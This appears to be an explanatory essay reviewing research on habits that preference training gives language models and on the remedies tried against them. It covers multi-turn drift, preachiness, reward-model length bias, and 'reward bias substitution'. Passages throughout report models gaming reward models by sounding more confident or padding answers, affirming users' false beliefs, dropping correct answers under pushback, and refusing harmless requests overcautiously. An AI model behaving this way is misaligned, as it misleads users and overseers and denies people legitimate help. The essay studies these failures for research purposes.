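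*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) summarises an earlier study that found almost the opposite: people were about 15 times as likely as language models to ask follow-up questions. Models may have changed since then, but both observations can also be true, because the timing of a question matters. A question asked before the answer can prevent a wrong guess, which an offer made afterwards comes too late to do.

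Preference training could encourage closing offers if raters take them as a sign of helpfulness, since even a slight preference can make a habit common. The model could also learn them from fine-tuning examples, or a company might request them in a system prompt to keep people talking. All three explanations are conjecture. A developer could test the first by counting one model's closing offers before and after preference training, but none seems to have published such a count.

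### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi measured drift over conversations by splitting instructions that models could follow in one message across several messages. In one mathematics problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

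The researchers prepared 600 instructions for six kinds of task: programming, database queries, calls to other software, mathematics, table captions and summaries. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The researchers ran each instruction ten times in each format on 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

Averaged over models and tasks, scores were 39% lower when the models received the instruction in pieces over several messages, although a figure caption in the paper gives 35%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on mathematics. To check whether splitting the instruction lost information, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces at once as a list. Scores stayed at about 95% of their original level, so most of the fall came from spreading the pieces over several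 messages. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, scores fell even when the instruction was split over only two messages.

The models became much less consistent. Scores in their best runs fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Even with the models' randomness set to its minimum, the gap was still around 30 points.

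### Early guesses and long answers

In the programming and mathematics conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and Hayashi suggest that a model that answers early fills gaps with assumptions, which then conflict with what the user adds.

Some of this difference may come from how the researchers measured it. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. If they calculated timing from the conversation's actual length, a correct first attempt would always count as late, even if it came in the model's second message.

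The researchers also sorted the ten runs of each instruction by average reply length, to compare runs of the same model on the same task. The runs with the shortest replies scored an average of 40.7, and those with the longest scored 35.6. For programming, the scores were 55.3 and 42.5. Calls to other software were an exception, with 41.5 for the shortest replies and 50.8 for the longest. The researchers suggest that long replies may contain more assumptions, but failure can also make replies longer, because an unsuccessful conversation goes on for longer and each new attempt tends to be longer than the last.

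This growth suggests that models build on earlier attempts instead of starting again. Even the correct programs averaged 850 characters when the instruction arrived in pieces, compared with 668 when it came in one message. Models also neglected the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, where the user supplied two documents per message, 20% of the citations after eight messages were to documents from the eighth message, but only about 8% were to documents from the second or third.

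### Rival explanations for getting lost

Laban and Hayashi did not compare models from before and after preference training, so their experiments don't show whether it contributes. It plausibly could, because a rater who judges one reply at a time may find a complete answer more helpful than a clarifying question, even if the question would have led to a better answer two messages later. Movva and colleagues found that raters in one dataset favoured direct answers, and that raters in another marked down answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. A model that learned these preferences would tend to guess when it should ask for clarification.

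Reward models take earlier messages into account. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski deleted everything before the user's last message, the score of the final reply changed by 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations in all 17 models they tested. The result doesn't show whether the scores favour replies that use the earlier messages correctly.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the root cause is a gap between what the user means and what the model infers, rather than a loss of underlying ability. They report that a method designed to close this gap considerably reduced the fall in performance across a range of models. Preference training could still contribute by influencing how a model fills in details missing from a request.

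Long context seems less likely to be the main cause, because the snowball problem takes only a few lines and scores on mathematics fell too. It may have contributed to the problems in the summary task, which involved tens of thousands of tokens, since models are known to overlook material in the middle of long texts. The model's own earlier answers may matter more than the amount of text, though this is also conjecture. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text consistently, so a wrong answer near the start could influence later ones even in a model with no preference training.

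The newest models in Laban and Hayashi's study date from spring 2025, so its figures may not hold for current ones. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, deteriorated about as much as the other models, and their replies were a third longer on average.

### When two Claude models talk

A conversation can also move steadily in one direction when the models have no task. In 2025, Anthropic reported that when it left two Claude models to talk freely to each other, their conversations drifted towards gratitude and spiritual themes. The company said it had not expected this tendency or intentionally trained for it.

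An open conversation differs from the other cases of drift because it has no question to drift from, but it suggests how a slight tendency could build up. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model makes each message 5% warmer than the one it receives. A human user would soon interrupt the trend by asking for something practical. Another copy of the model would add another 5%, and by the thirtieth message the conversation would be about four times as warm as at the start.

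Preference training could have caused such a leaning, as it seems to have caused the comforting boilerplate in Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI. The leaning could also have come from Claude's fine-tuning examples or from the many dialogues about consciousness and religion in pretraining text. We can't tell which from the finding alone. Anthropic could let two copies of the model from before preference training talk to each other, then two from after it, and compare how quickly each pair reached the same themes. The earlier copies would need some supervised fine-tuning, because a purely pretrained model might not sustain a conversation.

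## What reduces these habits, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce these habits at every stage, from the rules they give raters to filters on the finished model's output. Most remedies weaken the habit they target, but few people have checked what else changes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None had measured enough to show that its correction had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

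### Rules for models and raters

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists two of these habits among the faults of an overcautious model: lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance and adding needless warnings. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, also discourages preachiness. Such rules affect a model mainly through training, when developers turn them into example answers, instructions for raters or criteria for a judging model.

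Training documents that Business Insider obtained in 2025 show that contractors rating answers for Google and Meta had to flag, and sometimes rewrite, those that sounded judgemental. This included any hint of lecturing or nudging, even in conversations about sensitive subjects. One Google project, code-named Mint, gave contractors lists of sample replies to avoid.

If these ratings went into preference data, even moderate agreement among raters should have had a large effect. Suppose raters reject the preachy answer in 70% of pairs, the reward model learns this preference exactly, and β is 0.1. By the odds formula, a habit found in 20% of replies would then appear in about one in 19,000. Users were still complaining of preachy chatbots in 2026, so either real reward models learn the preference much less accurately or other rewards work against it. Neither Google nor Meta seems to have published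 figures on how well the instructions worked.

A friendlier tone can also make models less reliable. The documents suggest that the companies hoped it would increase engagement, but Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) in which fine-tuning five models on warmer conversations, with no preference training, made them affirm users' false beliefs about 40% more often. A reply can avoid preaching without being especially warm, but a rater looking for judgemental answers might also mark down a necessary correction.

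### Filtering and rebalancing the data

Filtering suits habits that a program can search for, such as the creature words that OpenAI removed from its training data. Lectures have no fixed vocabulary, so a developer would need people or another model to recognise them, and would risk deleting good advice too.

Rebalancing preference data changes how often answers with a given feature are preferred. Singhal and colleagues had found that longer answers tended to be preferred, and they tried balancing the data by length so that a reward model could no longer rely on length. Lamparth and colleagues collected the results for three datasets.

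| Dataset | Correlation between reward and length | Loss of accuracy in predicting preferences | Wins for the resulting chat model against the usual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 to −0.13 | 8.9 points | not reported |
| Stack | 0.55 to −0.09 | 8.1 points | 57% |
| RLCD | 0.67 to 0.62 | 6.9 points | 44% |

Balancing the data lowered the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT to 52.6%, when guessing would give 50%. On RLCD, it lowered accuracy by almost seven points and hardly reduced the bias. The size of the loss is uncertain, because Bu and colleagues later measured a drop of only 3.2 points with the same method on WebGPT. They also found that the reward model's failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer, an effect that an average would hide.

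Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining barely reduced general accuracy. Their pairs differed mainly in one feature, which taught the reward model to discount that feature. Balancing by length doesn't teach the model what to discount, and it can weaken the connection between length and useful detail.

Training data can also be designed to reduce drift. Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on "contrast instructions", which are similar instructions that call for different answers. Its accuracy on ordinary preference tests changed by at most one point, but people found a chat model trained with it more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%. Lamparth and colleagues caution that this result comes from a single run. Still, it suggests that answers can fit their questions better without a clear gain on standard accuracy tests.

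### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model requires new data and computing time. Two methods from 2026 edit a finished one instead.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, suppress particular neurons in a reward model while it is running. They chose five features that a program can count: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of the answer's words that also appear in the question. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with each feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method sets those neurons, less than 2% of the total, to their median values, so that they contribute the same amount to every score, however long or heavily formatted the answer is.

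In one example, a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn. A well-formatted answer refers to a made-up "autumn hormone", while a plain one correctly explains the loss of chlorophyll. The original reward model scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.03 against −3.05. With the neurons fixed, the correct answer scored higher, at −3.06 against −3.13.

The researchers then labelled preference data with reward models and trained chat models on the labels with DPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared the chat models' answers with its own. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on labels from GRM, a small reward model. The corrected win rate adjusts for answer length.

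| Training | Win rate | Corrected win rate | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 26.1% | 1,968 |
| Original reward model | 47.5% | 37.5% | 2,193 |
| With neurons fixed | 50.1% | 41.9% | 2,201 |
| With a simple length penalty | 40.2% | 44.5% | 1,571 |

Fixing the neurons raised both win rates but left the answers as long as before. The length penalty shortened the answers by 28% but lowered the ordinary win rate by seven points. A developer who mainly wants less padding might still choose the penalty.

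The gains were less consistent elsewhere. With a Gemma 2 model and the same reward model, the win rate fell from 57.2% to 56.6%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, accuracy rose by 1.9 points for GRM and fell by 0.8 for the other reward model tested. Suppressing one of the five features, word overlap with the question, could also reduce the reward for relevance, because an answer that stays on the question often repeats some of its words. But Shinoda and colleagues tested accuracy separately on pairs where the better answer had less overlap and pairs where it had more, and found little change in either direction.

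Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the reward model's last step. That step usually multiplies **h**, the list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, by a list of weights, **w**, and adds up the results. The method works in three stages:

1. It learns which patterns in **h** correspond to named features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. The training material includes answers rewritten to have more or less of a feature.
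2. For each feature, it finds a direction **C** that varies with the feature, and reduces the weights along it. It picks the amount that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference data within a fixed limit.
3. Given a new dataset, it estimates which features influence the scores most and applies those edits. It doesn't need to know which answers people preferred.

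Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the edit is

$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} - \lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{C}}{\mathbf{C}\cdot\mathbf{C}}\,\mathbf{C}$$

where λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, this gives the same scores as removing the direction **C** from **h**, which is how Fein and colleagues' correction worked. The differences are in how the method finds the direction, chooses the strength and decides which edits a dataset needs.

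Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard questions by 8.3 percentage points, from 52.5% to 60.8%. Accuracy rose by 18.0 points on a test built from arena votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, and by 6.9 on a third benchmark. The better of two retraining methods gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points on the same three tests, respectively. Before the edits, the reward models usually chose the wrong answer on the arena test. Afterwards, their average accuracy was still only about 51%, which is close to chance.

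Liu and colleagues also trained two chat models against an edited reward model and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers. They report less unnecessary verbosity and less sycophancy, with comparable quality. This goes further than most work on reward models because it checks the answers a chat model produces after training. However, verbosity and sycophancy are among the features the method targets, and an overall quality rating might not reveal an increase in the model's confidence or factual mistakes.

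### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues showed how such a change could go unnoticed. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, by reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model. For every 100 tokens in an answer, they subtracted 4 points from the reward in one condition, 8 in another and none in a third. They ran each condition with four random seeds.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
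|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct, free answer (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers dropped when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The stronger penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended, but it also cut the share of correct free answers from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose. That confidence also became a poorer guide to accuracy. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% with it. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems.

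Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" because they add words. Reward models already tend to score confident answers higher, so the model can recover some of the reward it loses on length by sounding surer. They call this *reward bias substitution*.

The run without a penalty shows that reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers did not test whether confidence earned more reward after the penalty. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only four, so the penalty may also have harmed free answers in some other way. Accuracy varied widely across the four runs with the strong penalty (95% interval 29% to 52%), and the experiment used one chat model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

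### Why a test of the reward model can miss it

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish a real improvement from a substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

Their proof uses an idealised case. Suppose an answer has three measurable features, length *L*, confidence *C* and true quality *Q*, and the reward is *L* + *C* + *Q*. In the starting model's answers, each feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *C* and *Q* are unrelated. Under the usual solution to the training objective, rewarding length raises the average of every other feature by its correlation with length, divided by β. Removing length from the reward takes that rise away again:

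$$\Delta C = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta Q = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between two features in the starting model's answers. With β = 1, removing the reward for length lowers average quality by half a standard deviation if longer answers tend to be better (ρ = 0.5), and raises it by the same amount if they tend to be worse (ρ = −0.5). It also raises confidence if longer answers tend to be less confident, as hedging would make them. The test score is the same in all these cases because the reward model, the correction and the test collection are the same, but the outcome depends on the model being trained.

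The researchers tested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-*n* sampling with 64 answers to each prompt. The first, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how reward rises with length over a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. It reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across the dataset from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The selected answers got worse for two reward models, improved for two, and showed no clear change for one. On school mathematics, the share of one model's selected answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

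Fein and colleagues' length correction did better. It improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models and made them worse for the fifth. Lamparth and Fein worked on both the correction and the new test, so an independent replication would be useful.

These gaps in testing appear to be common. In five of the 30 works surveyed, the correction made answers worse in at least one setting, counting the two corrections just described. Another twelve reported better answers after training or selection but did not check enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on answer quality.

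Lamparth and colleagues recommend several checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

- Use the corrected reward model to select answers or train a chat model, and measure the answers that result.
- Track features the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Judge quality by a method that doesn't share the reward's own criteria.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
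- Report how much the correction changes the spread of scores. Halving the spread has the same effect as doubling β, although it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction to find out whether it was merely too strong.

A developer who follows all of this can rule out substitution only among the features they measured, and there are many other possible replacements. Another group tested the same Skywork reward model on 17 features of answers and found that it rewarded ten that a strong judge disliked, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words.

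Correcting drift can have similar drawbacks. In 2023, Wu, Hu and colleagues trained a model with separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. When they gave relevance more weight, the model's answers became shorter and scored lower on accuracy and completeness. Some loss of completeness may be unavoidable in shorter answers, but they need not be less accurate.

### Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion

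Lamparth and colleagues also cite evidence that answers grow longer when a model judge grades them against a rubric. This evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who found that training with a strong judge made medical answers more complete but less relevant. They sorted 12,956 rubric criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that required the judge to verify a claim or penalise unwanted material carried 8.6%.

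During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On a seven-point scale, judges who saw no rubric scored the medical answers 2.9 points lower for conciseness and 1.1 lower for relevance, but 1.1 higher for completeness. A rubric that rewards disclaimers also creates an incentive to add one to every answer, which would produce needless warnings that no rater asked for.

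Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the criteria and the longer answers as a correlation. They did not train a model on a rebalanced rubric, and they ran each of their main configurations only once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests several remedies. Its score for whether an answer is appropriate to the request was 54.1 before training. Ordinary rubric training lowered it, and changing the weights of the criteria still left it at 25.3. A version with answers 42% shorter scored no better than the wordy one. A stronger KL penalty restored the score, but only because the model stopped learning. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset raised it to 66.3, so the data were sound and the problem arose when the developers turned the rubric into points to be added up.

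ProRubric, the remedy that worked, groups the separate criteria and combines them into a broader protocol for the judge. When both methods had the same length limit, judges preferred its answers to those from ordinary rubric training in 83% of decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science. These results suggest that length was a symptom of the problem, and that simply penalising long answers would have made them shorter but no better suited to the question.

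Training with rubrics can shorten answers rather than lengthen them. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training with a reusable set of medical criteria cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, and training with rubrics written by people cut it to 425. The effect on length evidently depends on the content of the criteria. The paper warns that short answers can still be repetitive or follow a template, and recommends checking for that separately.

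### Instructions and banned phrases

The easiest way to reduce these habits in a finished model is to tell it what to avoid. A developer can add or remove an instruction in minutes, but models follow such instructions unevenly, as Freeburg found with em dashes.

Asking for shorter answers can also make the result harder to judge. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which researchers changed only the length they requested from one model, and its win rate varied between 23% and 29% even though the benchmark corrects for length. Someone comparing a terse prompt with a normal one might therefore mistake part of the effect of length for a change in quality.

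A developer can also block phrases while the model writes. The simplest way is to set the probability of a chosen token to zero. This works for an em dash but not for "not X, but Y", because banning "not" would make ordinary negation nearly impossible. Backtracking samplers such as Antislop detect the whole phrase once it has appeared, go back to where it began, and make the model generate a different continuation. The model keeps its full vocabulary, but rewriting takes extra time.

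Backtracking solves the problem of common words, but a program that searches for a phrase still can't determine whether the phrase was needed. In Peng and colleagues' sample of the Mandarin "not X, but Y", nearly half the uses were needed, so a complete ban would remove almost as many useful corrections as unneeded or defective ones. The model might also make the same needless correction in other words, such as "Y rather than X", and counting only the banned phrase would then make the ban look completely successful.

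A narrower rule would do less harm: a second model could delete a correction only when the answer has already made it. OpenAI's instruction about goblins similarly allowed creatures that were clearly relevant. Both approaches depend on a model's judgement of relevance, which is harder to check than a list of words but closer to what users want.

### Does less preaching mean less safety?

Safety training is one source of preachiness, so reducing preachiness might make a model more dangerous. Cui and colleagues found a link between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting harmless ones, which suggests that this worry is reasonable, but their finding concerned refusals. A lecture may accompany a refusal, a partial answer or a complete answer, and removing it has different effects in each case.

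The invented scores used earlier to explain warnings can illustrate this. A direct answer scores +1 if the request is harmless and −20 if it is harmful, while a hedged answer that leaves out some details scores 0.5. Suppose a refusal scores 0 for a harmless request and 1 for a harmful one, the model starts by using all three responses equally often, and β is 0.1. To discourage preaching, the developer then subtracts 0.5 from the score of every hedged answer.

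| Chance of harm | Reply | Share before the deduction | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Direct | 21% | 95% |
| 3% | Hedged | 78% | 2% |
| 3% | Refused | 1% | 3% |
| 10% | Direct | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | Hedged | 98% | 27% |
| 10% | Refused | 2% | 73% |

The same deduction makes the model answer more fully when the risk is 3% and refuse more often when it is 10%. At 3%, the model becomes less safe because people who mean harm now usually get the details that the hedged answer left out. At 10%, most harmless users now get a refusal.

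Both drawbacks arise because the same deduction covers the warning and the missing details. A reward that penalises moral advice and scores the details separately could reduce preaching without making the information more dangerous. OpenAI's safe completions partly separate the two, but OpenAI's reported results don't include a count of lectures.

Independent tests seldom cover all the relevant outcomes. XSTest includes unsafe prompts but doesn't count lectures in answers that fully comply. The Swiss court test counted disclaimers, but its tasks were all legitimate, so it couldn't show whether a model with fewer disclaimers would help a criminal.

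There is some evidence that a correction can push a model towards refusing. Miao and colleagues (2025) retested a length penalty on three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the models' answers got worse again late in training. The remaining fault they identified was overcautious refusal, which a length penalty does not discourage because a refusal can be very short. They illustrated this with examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of a model trained without the penalty.
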